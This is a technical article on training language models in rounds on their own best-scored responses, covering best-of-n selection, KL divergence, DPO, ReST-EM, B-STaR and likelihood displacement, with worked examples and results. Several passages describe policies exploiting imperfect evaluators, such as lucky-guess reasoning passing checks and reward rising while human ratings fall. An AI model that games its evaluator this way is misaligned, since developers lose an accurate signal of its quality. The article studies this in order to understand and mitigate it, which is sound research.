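# Training language models in rounds on their own best-scored responses

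## The loop and its parts

Select-and-tune training improves a language model using text the model wrote. The model produces several responses to each of many prompts, an automated evaluator scores them, and developers fine-tune the model on the responses that scored best. The tuned model then produces the responses for the next round. Since 2022, researchers have applied the procedure to school mathematics, programming, translation and general chat. It has several names. *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* (Xiong, Dong and colleagues, 2023) lists reward-ranked fine-tuning, iterative fine-tuning and rejection sampling fine-tuning as the same method. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) counts it among the most common techniques for tuning models to preferences and among the least documented.

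The loop is attractive because it lowers the cost of training data. People don't have to write the responses, or even read them, as long as an automatic procedure can tell good ones from bad. But because no one has to read the responses, a bad one that the procedure passes is used for training just like a good one.

### One prompt through one round

A language model can be treated as a policy that assigns a probability π(y | x) to every possible response y to a prompt x. The starting policy, π₀, is usually a model that developers have already trained on human-written demonstrations. A round is one pass of generating, scoring, selecting and tuning, and πₜ is the policy after round t.

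Suppose one of the prompts is "Three pencils cost 40 cents. How much do twelve cost?" The round begins with sampling, in which the model draws n responses at random from π₀. The draws are random because a model that always gave its most likely response would produce the same one every time, leaving nothing to choose from. Lambert reports that 10 to 30 or more responses per prompt is typical, with the temperature (the setting that controls how random the draws are) between 0.7 and 1.0. This example uses four responses. Two of them divide twelve by three, multiply 40 cents by four and reach $1.60. Another multiplies 40 cents by twelve and gets $4.80. The last adds twelve and four, gets sixteen, and writes $1.60.

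Next comes scoring. A program that compares the final answer with the known one gives three of the responses a 1 and the $4.80 response a 0. Selection follows, and here the simplest rule is to keep everything with a score of 1. (Other rules keep only the top response for each prompt, or everything above a threshold, and they differ in what they do to the policy.)

The fourth step is supervised fine-tuning, the ordinary way of training a model on examples. It adjusts the weights so as to lower the loss

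$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}} = -\sum_i \log \pi(y_i \mid x, y_{<i}),$$

where $y_i$ is the i-th token (a word or piece of a word) of a selected response and $y_{<i}$ stands for the tokens before it. Lowering the loss makes the selected responses more probable. Finally the loop repeats, with π₁ in place of π₀.

If tuning reproduced the selected data perfectly, the wrong answer would vanish, the sound method would grow from half of all responses to two thirds, and the lucky addition would grow from a quarter to a third. In the next round the program would pass every response, so selection would not reduce the lucky addition's share.

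Lucky guesses that earn good scores are a known problem. In *STaR*, Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022) explicitly assume that reasoning which leads to a correct answer is better than reasoning which does not. This is surely true on average but false in some cases. *Don't lie to your friends* (2025), which trains groups of cooperating models to answer questions, adds a safeguard. It first looks for sequences of actions, such as searching and then answering, that reliably score well over many attempts, then picks the best single attempt that follows such a sequence.

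### Scores and what they stand for

The evaluator gives each response a score, r(x, y). The response's true quality, q(x, y), is whatever the developers want the score to measure. The two are always equal only if the evaluator is perfect. Evaluators come in three kinds.

An exact check is a program that compares a response with a known answer or runs tests on it. The score is typically 1 or 0, as in *Beyond Human Data* (2023), which applies the loop to mathematics and code. Exact checks take little compute and are consistent, but they only work on problems with checkable answers, and they may miss some of what the developers care about, as in the pencils example.

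Where no answer key exists, developers often use a reward model, a model trained on preference labels to give a response a numerical score. The labels come as preference pairs: two responses to the same prompt, of which a labeller preferred one ($y_w$, the winner) to the other ($y_l$, the loser). In the setup of *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025), the reward model starts from an existing model checkpoint with a fresh, randomly initialised prediction layer, and training fits it to such pairs. The standard assumption, the Bradley-Terry model, turns scores into probabilities:

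$$P(y_w \text{ preferred to } y_l) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

If one response scores a point higher than another, a labeller has a 73% chance of preferring it. If the scores are equal, the chance is 50%. Only the difference between scores matters, so adding ten points to every response to a prompt doesn't change these probabilities.

The remaining kind is the judge, a language model prompted to grade or compare responses. *LegalDrill* (2026), a method for teaching legal reasoning to small models, offers an example, although it uses the judge to measure results. Qwen3-8B reads a piece of reasoning and marks the whole piece as incorrect if it finds any potential error. A judge needs neither an answer key nor labelled pairs, but its verdicts depend on the abilities and tendencies of the underlying model.

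### Distance from the start, and tuning on pairs

Since a score is only a stand-in for quality, developers usually want to know how far tuning has carried the policy from where it began. The common measure is the KL divergence from a reference policy:

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\log \frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right].$$

With natural logarithms, the divergence is measured in nats. It is zero when the two policies agree. If the reference splits its probability evenly between two responses and the tuned policy splits it 90 to 10, the divergence is about 0.37 nats. The order of the two policies matters. Dong, Xiong and colleagues (2023) prefer this order in *RAFT* because it heavily penalises a policy for favouring responses that the initial model would almost never give.

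Supervised fine-tuning in its plain form throws away the responses that lost. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues introduced in *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), learns from winners and losers together. The derivation starts from a familiar goal: maximise the expected score minus β times the KL divergence from the reference, where β sets how expensive distance is. The best policy for that goal has a known form. It multiplies the reference probability of each response by exp(r/β) and rescales so that the probabilities sum to one. Solving this formula for r gives

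$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)} + \text{a term that depends only on } x.$$

Put into the Bradley-Terry model, which uses only differences between scores for the same prompt, the awkward last term cancels. What remains is a loss on the policy itself, with no separate reward model:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\left(\beta \log\frac{\rho(y_w)}{\rho(y_l)}\right)\right], \qquad \rho(y) = \frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}.$$

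Here $\pi_\theta$ is the policy in training, the ratio ρ(y) compares its probability for a response with the reference's, and the average is over all preference pairs. DPO trains the policy to raise the winner's ratio relative to the loser's. Training usually starts at the reference, where both ratios equal one and the loss on every pair is log 2, or 0.69. With β at 0.1, doubling the winner's probability and halving the loser's lowers the loss on that pair to 0.63. Pairs that the policy still ranks wrongly have the largest effect on the weights, and Rafailov and colleagues found that a version without this weighting could make the model degenerate. The loss depends only on the winner's ratio relative to the loser's, so it can fall while both responses become less probable, and Lambert reports that this often happens.

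DPO removes the need for a separate reward model during tuning, but a select-and-tune loop still needs an evaluator to decide which response is best.

### Neighbouring methods

Sampling and scoring become part of a loop only when the model is trained on the selected responses. A deployed system can instead use best-of-n sampling, in which it draws n responses to a user's question and shows the one with the best score. Lambert notes that the "Pro" tiers of chat products often rely on related techniques. This leaves the weights unchanged, so the model doesn't improve and the system must generate n responses to every question. Dong and colleagues describe their loop as repeatedly training the model to imitate its own best-of-n selection, which moves the extra computation from use to training. Developers can also combine the two. In the translation experiments in *Reinforced Self-Training (ReST)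 for Language Modeling* (Gulcehre, Paine and colleagues, 2023), a tuned model with fewer than ten samples per sentence matched the reward-model score that the supervised baseline reached with 200.

Online reinforcement learning updates the weights after every batch and uses the updated model to write the next batch of responses. In a select-and-tune loop, one fixed policy writes all the responses for a round, and the model moves away from that policy as it is tuned on them. Separating generation from tuning has practical advantages. According to Dong and colleagues, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the usual online algorithm at the time, keeps four models in memory at once, whereas their loop can load one at a time. Developers can also inspect the selected responses before training on them.

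In 2023, Gulcehre and colleagues tested their loop on German-to-English translation. One round raised the model's average reward from 70.9 to 77.8, while PPO with a similar amount of data raised it to 71.6. PPO also lowered BLEU, a measure of overlap with reference translations, by nearly 8 points, while the loop did not lower it. These results are weak evidence about current methods. Lambert, writing in September 2026, cites several later comparisons in which online methods slightly outperform DPO and its variants, and he describes current reasoning models as products mainly of reinforcement learning.

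Training in rounds differs from online reinforcement learning by degree. The policy gradient, the direction in which reinforcement learning moves the weights, is the average of the score times the gradient of log π(y | x). When the score is 1 or 0, wrong responses contribute nothing, and right ones contribute exactly what they would in supervised fine-tuning. Zelikman and colleagues point this out for their own method. The match is exact only at the first step after sampling and loosens as tuning continues, so a loop with one batch per round would be online reinforcement learning.

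*Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey, classes DPO in rounds as an on-policy method, meaning it trains on the current policy's own responses. Lambert distinguishes the strict sense of the term, in which the data come from the latest weights, from a looser sense, in which they come from the same family of models. *ReST-RL* (2025) combines rounds with online training: each round filters stored responses by score and keeps only their openings as starting points, then an online algorithm samples new continuations and trains on them.

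Self-critique is easier to distinguish from the loop because it leaves the model's weights unchanged. The model writes an answer, receives comments on it and writes a better one, all within a single session. *Teaching Models to Improve on Tape* (2024) describes a session with a limited number of attempts, after which the system returns the highest-scoring one. The distinction is less clear in this paper, however, because it also uses that highest score as a reward to train the model, through reinforcement learning, to make better use of the comments.

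### Lineage

The alternation of search and imitation began with board games. Anthony, Tian and Barber (2017), in *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search*, called it expert iteration and tried it on Hex. A slow tree search picked strong moves, a neural network learned to imitate them, and the improved network then guided the next search. Starting from no knowledge of the game, the final player defeated MoHex 1.0, a former champion program. The rules of Hex determine who has won, so the method did not rely on a fallible evaluator. In 2022, Zelikman and colleagues applied the idea to written reasoning with GPT-J, a model of six billion parameters, and replaced the search with a check of the final answer. When the model failed, they showed it the correct answer and had it produce reasoning that led there. Each round started again from the original model and trained it on the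 new data, to avoid overfitting. On a test of commonsense questions, the trained model scored 72.5%, close to the 73.0% of a fine-tuned model thirty times larger.

In 2023, Dong and colleagues replaced the exact check with a reward model and kept the best response to each prompt, which extended the method to tasks without answer keys, such as dialogue. Gulcehre and colleagues split each round into a Grow step, which samples a large batch, and several Improve steps, which tune on it with a rising score threshold, so that a batch that takes a lot of compute to sample is used several times. Xu, Lee and colleagues (2023) then proposed iterative DPO in *Some things are more CRINGE than others*. Their model writes four responses to each prompt, a reward model scores them, and the best and worst form a preference pair. A second round raised the win rate against an older OpenAI model from 50.2% to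 53.6%, but it also added 20,000 prompts, so the gain cannot be attributed to repetition alone. Xiong and colleagues keep π₀ as the reference policy in every round, while *AIPO* (2024) updates the reference each time, so the model can drift as far in each round as it did in the last.

How many rounds are worth running remains an empirical matter. *LegalDrill* ran four and got most of its improvement from the first two.

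### The evaluator's mistakes

In every design, each new round starts from a policy that has learned from the responses the evaluator accepted in the previous round. Problems appeared early. Gulcehre and colleagues found that the reward kept rising with further Grow steps, but human ratings were highest after one. *AIPO* reports that iterative DPO on a model's own responses made them longer and less informative.

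*Compositional Self-Improvement* (2026) checked the answers that models generated for their own training as the problems grew larger each round. In every round, more than 96% of the filtered answers to addition problems were correct. Without the filter, the share fell from 38.0% to 3.2%. Part of that fall comes from the longer sums, which give more chances for carrying errors, and it is hard to tell how much comes from the models training on their earlier mistakes.

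In a later round, sound solutions might outweigh a lucky addition, or training might reinforce the addition as another method that works. This raises the question of whether further rounds correct the evaluator's mistakes or build on them, and what determines which happens.

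## Selecting the best responses

The responses that developers keep follow a different probability distribution from the policy's own, and developers then tune the policy to reproduce the new distribution. This analysis assumes that tuning reproduces it perfectly. Real training falls short of that, but the assumption separates the effect of selection from the effect of training and makes the results of several rounds easy to calculate.

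### Selection rules

Developers can keep the highest-scoring of n responses to each prompt, called best of n, or keep every response that scores above a cutoff. A pass/fail check is a cutoff on a score with only two values. For DPO, developers keep the best and worst of the n responses as a preference pair.

To see what best of n does, let F(s) be the probability that a single response from the policy scores s or less. The best of n independent draws scores s or less only when all n of them do, which has probability F(s)ⁿ. For an individual response this means

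$$\pi^{(n)}(y\mid x) = n\,F(r(x,y))^{\,n-1}\,\pi(y\mid x).$$

With n = 4, a response that outscores 99% of the others becomes almost four times as probable. A median response becomes half as probable, and one that outscores only 10% becomes 250 times less probable.

*BOND* (Sessa, Dadashi and colleagues, 2024) points out that best-of-n selection depends only on how the responses rank, so rescaling the scores without changing their order has no effect. It also shows that best of n is the exact solution of the objective from which DPO starts (expected score minus β times the KL divergence) if the score is the logarithm of a response's percentile and β is 1/(n − 1). A larger n therefore corresponds to a weaker penalty on KL divergence, with β equal to 1/3 for best of 4 and 1/63 for best of 64.

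The distance itself follows from the same formula. Write u for a response's percentile, F(r(x, y)). Under the old policy, u is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. Under best of n it has density nuⁿ⁻¹, and the KL divergence is the average logarithm of that density:

$$\mathrm{KL} = \int_0^1 n u^{n-1}\log\!\left(n u^{n-1}\right)du = \log n - \frac{n-1}{n}.$$

When the new policy learns to produce the best of n responses from the old policy, its KL divergence from the old policy is 0.64 nats for n = 4. A response from the new policy outscores one from the old policy with probability n/(n + 1), or 80% for n = 4.

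A threshold that keeps a share p of the responses multiplies the probability of each one it keeps by 1/p, so the KL divergence from the old policy is log(1/p). At a divergence of 0.64 nats, it keeps the top 53% of responses, and the new policy's win rate against the old one is only 74%. Gui, Gârbacea and Veitch (2024), in *BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling*, proved that best of n comes within one percentage point of the highest win rate possible at any given KL divergence. But the evaluator's own ranking decides which response wins, so the result applies to true quality only as far as the ranking matches it.

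What a best-and-worst pair does to the policy depends on the loss. If the evaluator always ranks two responses the same way, the DPO loss keeps falling as the winner gains on the loser, and tuning has no finite distribution to reach. Gui and colleagues calculated where it should stop. When a policy matches best of n exactly, the log-ratio of the winner's probability to the loser's exceeds its starting value by an average of

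$$(n-1)\left(1 + \tfrac12 + \dots + \tfrac{1}{n-1}\right),$$

which is 5.5 for n = 4. Their loss penalises any departure from this number in either direction. It still fixes only the gap between the two responses, so the model can lower the probability of both, and in their experiments it tended to shift probability to very long responses. Adding ordinary fine-tuning on the winners largely cured this.

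### Several rounds of best of n

If F is the distribution function of the starting policy's scores, one round of best of n changes it to Fⁿ. Each further round raises it to the power n again, so after k rounds it is F to the power nᵏ. Therefore, k rounds of best of n are equivalent to one round of best of nᵏ from the starting policy. For example, three rounds with n = 4 are equivalent to best of 64, which has a KL divergence from the starting policy of log 64 − 63/64, or about 3.17 nats.

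| Rounds of best of 4 | Equivalent single round | KL from the start (nats) | Win rate against the start | Half of all responses now come from the start's top |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | best of 4 | 0.64 | 80% | 16% |
| 2 | best of 16 | 1.84 | 94% | 4.2% |
| 3 | best of 64 | 3.17 | 98.5% | 1.1% |

Three rounds of drawing four responses take twelve draws per prompt, where a direct best of 64 would take 64. Lin, Lin and colleagues (2023) tuned the 3-billion-parameter OpenLLaMA model on best-of-n responses in *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF* and found rounds far more sample-efficient than always drawing from the starting model. The pressure on the evaluator is easy to underestimate because each round draws so few responses. A fourth round would amount to best of 256, and by then any bad responses that the evaluator places in its top 1% would make up much of the policy's output.

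Sessa and colleagues tested the idea on XSum, a summarisation task, with a T5 model. They update the policy continuously, training it to imitate best of n from a separate "anchor" policy. With a fixed anchor, the reward levelled off, and did so sooner with n = 4 than with 8 or 16. When they replaced the anchor with the current policy every 1,000 steps, the reward kept rising even with n = 2 and n = 4, at about the same KL divergence per unit of reward. This fits the prediction that small selections accumulate, although it doesn't test the exponent. Google used a variant with n = 2 to tune its Gemma 1.1 models.

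The calculation assumes that the evaluator stays the same, that scores are continuous so no two responses tie, and that tuning fits the selected distribution perfectly. If responses can tie, the Fⁿ rule for scores still holds, but the KL formula is no longer exact. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, showed that log n − (n − 1)/n, which earlier work commonly treated as the exact divergence, is an upper bound. Their counterexample has two equally likely responses, one scoring 1 and the other 0. Best of n returns the lower-scoring one with probability 1/2ⁿ, so the true divergence never exceeds log 2, or 0.69 nats, while the formula grows without limit. They also proved that the formula overestimates the divergence by at most 2n(n − 1)δ, where δ is the probability of the most likely response. For best of 64, the error is therefore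 below 0.1 nats if no response has a probability above about 1 in 80,000. Long free-form answers can easily meet this condition, unlike one-word answers.

The least realistic assumption is that the model fits the selected responses perfectly. When Gui and colleagues fine-tuned Pythia-2.8B on the best of eight responses, it improved only marginally in both dialogue and summarisation. Training with their combined loss, which also uses the worst responses, brought it much closer to actual best-of-n sampling. Sessa and colleagues likewise found that training only to imitate best-of-8 responses worked less well than their mixed objective. So k rounds of training aim for best of nᵏ, but in practice may achieve much less.

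### Filters, and why a perfect check should need one round

Some evaluators accept or reject each response independently of the others. Let a(x, y) be the probability that the evaluator accepts response y. One round of filtering and perfect tuning gives

$$\pi_{t+1}(y\mid x) = \frac{a(x,y)\,\pi_t(y\mid x)}{Z_t(x)}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \pi_t(y\mid x) \propto a(x,y)^t\,\pi_0(y\mid x),$$

where $Z_t(x)$ is the policy's average acceptance rate on the prompt. If a judge whose verdicts vary accepts one response 90% of the time and another 60% of the time, each round multiplies the odds between them by 1.5. After three rounds the first has gained on the second by a factor of 3.4. (What this does when the judge errs is a subject for a later section.)

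With a deterministic check, however, a is always 0 or 1, so raising it to a power doesn't change it. The first round removes every failing response, as in the pencils example, and there are none left to remove in the second. A fixed score threshold also has its full effect in one round. Developers can continue selecting in later rounds by raising the threshold, as Gulcehre and colleagues did. If each round keeps only the top quarter, three rounds keep the top 1/64, at a KL divergence of log 64, or 4.16 nats.

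*Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* (Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues, 2024) models people's choices as a softer filter. Users pick one of K generated images, each with probability proportional to exp(r), where r is the image's reward, and a new model learns only from the picks. As K grows, the effect of each round approaches multiplying every image's probability by exp(r) and renormalising. In that limit, the model after t rounds maximises expected reward with a KL penalty of weight β = 1/t for moving away from the original model. More rounds therefore have the same effect as a weaker penalty, even though the training contains no explicit reward or penalty.

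Further rounds of training often help even when the check is exact and one round should be enough. This is partly because the model fits the selected responses imperfectly, so it still gives some failing responses that later rounds can filter out.

Finite sampling also limits what the model can learn in each round. Suppose the model solves a hard problem 1% of the time. In the ideal calculation, a single round raises this to 100%. With 32 draws, however, the chance of finding at least one correct solution is 28%, and if none is found, the problem contributes nothing to training. If learning from other problems raises the success rate to 5%, the chance of finding a correct solution in the next round is 81%. Transfer between prompts thus adds new problems to the training set, and their solutions may help with problems that are still unsolved.

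### Deriving the loop from expectation-maximisation

*Beyond Human Data* gives this kind of loop a formal basis and calls it ReST-EM. EM stands for expectation-maximisation, a statistical method that alternates between estimating something unobserved, here the distribution of successful responses, and refitting a model to the estimate.

With a score of 0 or 1, the chance that the policy succeeds on a prompt is

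$$P_\theta(x) = \sum_y \pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,r(x,y).$$

The aim is to raise log P, but no one can sum over every possible response. So bring in any other distribution q over responses, multiply and divide by it, and use the fact that the logarithm of an average is at least the average of the logarithms (Jensen's inequality):

$$\log P_\theta(x) = \log \mathbb{E}_{y\sim q}\!\left[\frac{r(x,y)\,\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{q(y\mid x)}\right] \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}_{q}[\log r(x,y)] - \mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,\pi_\theta).$$

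L denotes the right-hand side of the inequality. The expectation step holds the policy fixed and maximises L over q. The best q is proportional to r(x, y)π(y | x), which is the current policy restricted to passing responses, and it turns the inequality into an equality. In practice, developers carry out this step by sampling responses and discarding the failures. The maximisation step then holds q fixed and adjusts the policy to maximise L. Only the average of log π(y | x) over q depends on the policy, so this step is supervised fine-tuning on the passing responses.

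Neither step can lower L. Since L equals log P after each expectation step, the average log pass rate can't fall from one round to the next. This guarantee applies only to passing the check on the training prompts. Performance on new problems can still fall, and responses can still pass with unsound reasoning, such as the lucky addition.

In the derivation, an exact expectation step gives every prompt equal weight, but without a cap, the pool of passing samples contains far more solutions to easy problems than to hard ones. The ReST-EM experiments reduced this imbalance by keeping at most ten solutions per problem.

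### ReST-EM in practice

The 2023 experiments used PaLM 2, then Google's model family. In each round, the researchers sampled 32 solutions to each of 7,500 training problems from MATH, a competition mathematics dataset, or 64 solutions to each of 2,342 introductory programming problems from APPS. They scored the solutions with exact checks, then fine-tuned a fresh copy of the original model on those that passed.

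Accuracy on the MATH test set rose by 5.94 percentage points for the small model and 6.34 for the large one. On APPS, a small coding version gained 5.6 points and the large model gained 6.4. The larger models gained slightly more despite their higher starting scores.

To test whether repetition helped, the researchers gave the large model a single round on MATH with three times as many sampled solutions per problem. It reached 40.3%, compared with 41.0% after two ordinary rounds and 41.9% after three. Three rounds therefore scored about 1.6 points higher than one round with the same number of samples. Variance between runs could be similarly large. In another test, training on 4,000 questions gave slightly worse results than training on 2,000, which the researchers attributed to this variance. Repeating the runs would have taken too much compute.

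On APPS, most of the gain came in the first round. The second round lowered accuracy on APPS and on HumanEval, a separate programming test. Accuracy on the training problems kept rising for both training tasks, so the researchers suspected overfitting. APPS is more prone to it because it has about a third as many problems as the other task. The steady rise also shows how far real tuning is from the ideal, in which training accuracy would jump to 100% at once on every problem the model could find a solution to.

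Other results also suggest that coverage matters. Accuracy improved most on problems that the base model solved between 25% and 75% of the time, and less on those it solved less often. The small model learned more from the large model's solutions than from its own, which the researchers attribute to the large model having solved more problems.

### Losing diversity

Selection needs variety to work on, so a loop that makes responses more alike leaves less for its later rounds to achieve.

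When scores are continuous, selecting the best responses necessarily reduces variety. Ferbach and colleagues proved that in their loop the average of exp(r) rises each round by at least an amount proportional to its variance, and that this variance goes to zero. If the starting model gives the top score some probability, the policy converges to the starting distribution restricted to top-scoring outputs. Best of n also shifts the policy toward top-scoring outputs. The usual KL divergence makes the loss of variety look small because it averages over responses that the new policy still gives. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) also bounds the divergence in the opposite direction, which averages over the starting policy's responses, by n − 1 − log n. For best of 64 with continuous scores, this is 58.8 nats, compared with 3.17 in the usual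 direction, because many responses that the starting policy gave readily have almost disappeared.

A perfect pass/fail check would do less damage because it leaves correct methods in their original proportions. Variety among correct solutions may still shrink over many rounds, since a limited sample can miss rare methods. A correct method that appears in 2% of responses is missing from 32 draws about half the time, and a model that copied such a sample exactly would never use that method on that prompt again. Sampling at a low temperature adds to the effect by favouring methods that are already common. At a temperature of 0.7, a 60/40 split between two correct openings becomes 64/36 in the first batch and, if the model copies each batch exactly, 77/23 by the third.

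Zeng, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *B-STAR*, measured the decline directly. They trained Mistral-7B on MATH for nine rounds of 500 steps, drawing 32 responses per problem at a temperature of 1.0, which does not favour common responses in this way. They tracked two abilities:

- *Exploration* is the model's ability to produce varied correct responses. Its main measure, pass@K-S, is the share of problems for which K draws contain at least S different correct responses. Ordinary pass@K is the case S = 1. They also counted the proportion of distinct equations among correct responses.
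- *Exploitation* is the evaluator's ability to pick out good responses. Its measure is the share of problems for which the S highest-scoring of K responses are all correct.

When the loop checked only final answers, the proportion of distinct equations fell sharply. Pass@K-S rose at first and then declined, and pass@K ended up close to that of a model fine-tuned only on the original solutions. Exploitation was less affected. The paper's abstract describes a decline, but the measure kept improving on MATH.

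Zeng and colleagues also tried adding a process reward model, which scores each step of a solution, and this preserved diversity. They suggest that checking only the answer favours uniform reasoning, while step scores reward different kinds of good reasoning. But there may be another explanation, because their formula does little to select among correct solutions. It adds the step-based score, between −1 and 1, to one point for a correct answer, and keeps responses that total above zero. Almost every correct response therefore passes, along with wrong ones whose steps score well.

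Their remedy, B-STaR, adjusts the sampling temperature and the score threshold before each round. For each prompt it computes a balance score,

$$\min\left(\frac{n'}{n^*},\,1\right)\cdot\frac{n'}{n},$$

where n is the number of responses selected, n′ the number of different correct ones among them, and n* the number wanted. The first factor penalises having too few correct responses and the second penalises a high share of wrong or duplicate ones. With n* = 6, selecting eight responses of which six are correct and different scores 0.75, while selecting just three, all correct and different, scores 0.5. The method tries a grid of settings on 600 training problems and uses the pair with the highest average. In the mathematics run the temperature rose from 0.5 in the first round to 1.1 in the last, and the threshold dropped from 0 to −0.1.

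The comparison below is for Mistral-7B, with each round training the previous round's model further. Figures are the percentages of test problems solved in one attempt or in at least one of 32 attempts.

| Training | MATH, 1 attempt | MATH, 32 attempts | GSM8K, 1 attempt | GSM8K, 32 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original solutions only | 17.0 | 60.8 | 36.6 | 88.5 |
| Loop with answer check | 23.0 | 57.2 | 44.0 | 88.1 |
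| Loop with answer check and step scores | 23.2 | 62.6 | 46.8 | 91.4 |
| B-STaR | 27.8 | 67.2 | 53.8 | 93.6 |

The plain loop made the model better at answering correctly on the first attempt, but on MATH it reduced the number of problems the model could solve in 32 attempts. B-STaR's advantage depended on changing the temperature and threshold over time. A loop that used their final values from the beginning scored only 18.2% on MATH. The advantage was smaller with a stronger model, Llama-3.1-8B, where B-STaR reached 29.2% and the best of the other loops 28.2%.

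*Beyond Human Data* had reported better coverage. After ReST-EM, the large PaLM 2 model had a higher pass@K than the base model at every K tested, though the gap was typically widest at K = 1. Those experiments ran for fewer rounds, restarted from the base model each time and used a much stronger base model. Restarting can't fully explain the better coverage, because Zeng and colleagues' own version of ReST-EM, which selected responses only by checking their answers, solved 60.0% of MATH problems within 32 attempts, slightly below the 60.8% after training on the original solutions.

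Mixing in reference data also preserves variety. If half of each round's training data comes from the starting policy, a perfectly fitted policy always gives every response at least half its original probability. Ferbach and colleagues proved that with such a mixture, the average of exp(r) still ends up higher than at the start, as long as the starting scores vary.

Developers can also change the training objective. *An Energy-Based Perspective on Machine Learning* (2026) contrasts repeated imitation of best-of-n responses with a method that keeps best-of-n sampling in the deployed system and trains the model to supply good candidates for it. Since only the best candidate has to succeed, the model learns to mix its strongest responses with more varied ones, and it explores more as n grows. The deployed system must still generate and score n responses for each prompt.

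## Tuning on the selected responses

A language model computes the probabilities of all its responses from the same weights, so an update meant for one response also changes the probabilities of others. The two main kinds of update are supervised fine-tuning on the selected responses (imitation) and DPO on pairs of selected and rejected responses. They differ in their side effects and in which of the evaluator's mistakes they pass on to the model.

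### Two updates on one prompt

Suppose the policy can give only three responses to the pencils problem. It gives a sound solution with three lines of working 50% of the time, a four-line solution with an error in its last line 30% of the time, and an answer with no working 20% of the time. The evaluator selects the sound solution and rejects the faulty one, and the answer with no working stays out of the training data.

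If the policy had a separate adjustable score for each response, both updates would do what developers want. Imitation would raise the sound solution's score and lower all the others. DPO would raise the sound solution's score and lower the faulty one's by the same amount.

Now suppose the policy has only one adjustable weight, θ, which multiplies the number of lines of working:

$$\pi_\theta(y) \propto \pi_0(y)\,e^{\theta\,\cdot\,\text{lines}(y)}.$$

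The average response has 2.7 lines, so imitating a three-line solution pushes θ up. This favours the four-line faulty solution even more than the three-line one. DPO only compares the two solutions, and the selected one is shorter, so DPO pushes θ down. Both solutions then lose probability to the bare answer.

| | Sound solution (selected) | Faulty solution (rejected) | Bare answer |
|---|---|---|---|
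| Start | 50% | 30% | 20% |
| Separate scores, imitation until the loss stops falling | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Separate scores, DPO until the selected-to-rejected ratio grows by 1.65 | 59.7% | 21.7% | 18.6% |
| One shared weight, imitation until the loss stops falling | 51.2% | 36.6% | 12.2% |
| One shared weight, DPO until the selected-to-rejected ratio grows by 1.65 | 31.7% | 11.5% | 56.8% |

Real models have billions of weights, but the same thing can happen whenever two responses have enough in common. Let $g_w$ and $g_l$ be the gradients of the winner's and loser's log-probabilities with respect to the weights. For a small step,

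$$\text{imitation: } \Delta\log\pi(y_l) \approx \eta\, g_w\!\cdot g_l, \qquad \text{DPO: } \Delta\log\pi(y_w) \approx \eta'\left(\lVert g_w\rVert^2 - g_w\!\cdot g_l\right),$$

where η and η′ are positive step sizes. Imitation raises the rejected response whenever the two gradients point in broadly the same direction. If their overlap is larger than $\lVert g_w\rVert^2$, DPO lowers the selected response.

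Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, call this fall in the winner's probability "likelihood displacement". They derived a similar condition from the model's internal representations of the two responses, and tested it on small models of the time. When they trained OLMo-1B on a single prompt to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 85% to 1% on average at its lowest point, and "Yes" was among the words that became more likely. They also had Llama-3-8B-Instruct write two responses to each of a set of unsafe prompts, then used DPO to train it to prefer refusals. Both responses were refusals in over 70% of the pairs, and the refusal rate on the training prompts fell from 74.4% to 33.4%. Adding an imitation term to the loss prevented the fall, and training on only the 5% of pairs with the least similar responses produced an even higher refusal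 rate.

Pairs of similar responses are likely to become more common in later rounds, because an improved policy will often write two good responses to the same prompt. *DPO-Shift* (2025) found that displacement also occurs on test data. According to *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025), a DPO step raises a response's probability only if the response's true chance of winning a comparison exceeds the chance the current policy implies.

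These differences affect which of the evaluator's mistakes the policy learns from. Under imitation, a bad response that the evaluator accepts becomes a training target, while a good response that it wrongly rejects is only dropped from the data. DPO also trains against the wrongly rejected response, so the policy learns from both kinds of mistake. Displacement can do harm even when the evaluator has ranked every pair correctly, by moving probability to responses the evaluator never scored.

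### Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization

Pang, Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization*, combined the two updates. Their loss adds the winner's negative log-likelihood, divided by its length in tokens, to the DPO loss:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(y_w, y_l) \;-\; \alpha\,\frac{\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{|y_w|}.$$

The researchers set α to 1 and started from Llama-2-70B-Chat. In each round, the policy generated 30 solutions to each of about 7,500 school math problems from GSM8K. The researchers used an exact check on the final answer to separate correct solutions from wrong ones, then formed ten pairs per problem, or 55,000 to 60,000 in total after filtering. They added the human-written solution to the correct solutions so that every problem had at least one. Each round started from the previous round's policy, which also served as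 the DPO reference, and trained only on new samples for the same problems. They ran similar experiments on MATH and on ARC-Challenge, a set of multiple-choice science questions.

| Test accuracy (%) | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 55.6 | 73.1 | 78.0 | 81.1 | 81.6 |
| ARC-Challenge | 77.8 | 84.8 | 86.2 | 86.7 | – |
| MATH | 12.5 | 17.7 | 19.9 | 20.8 | – |

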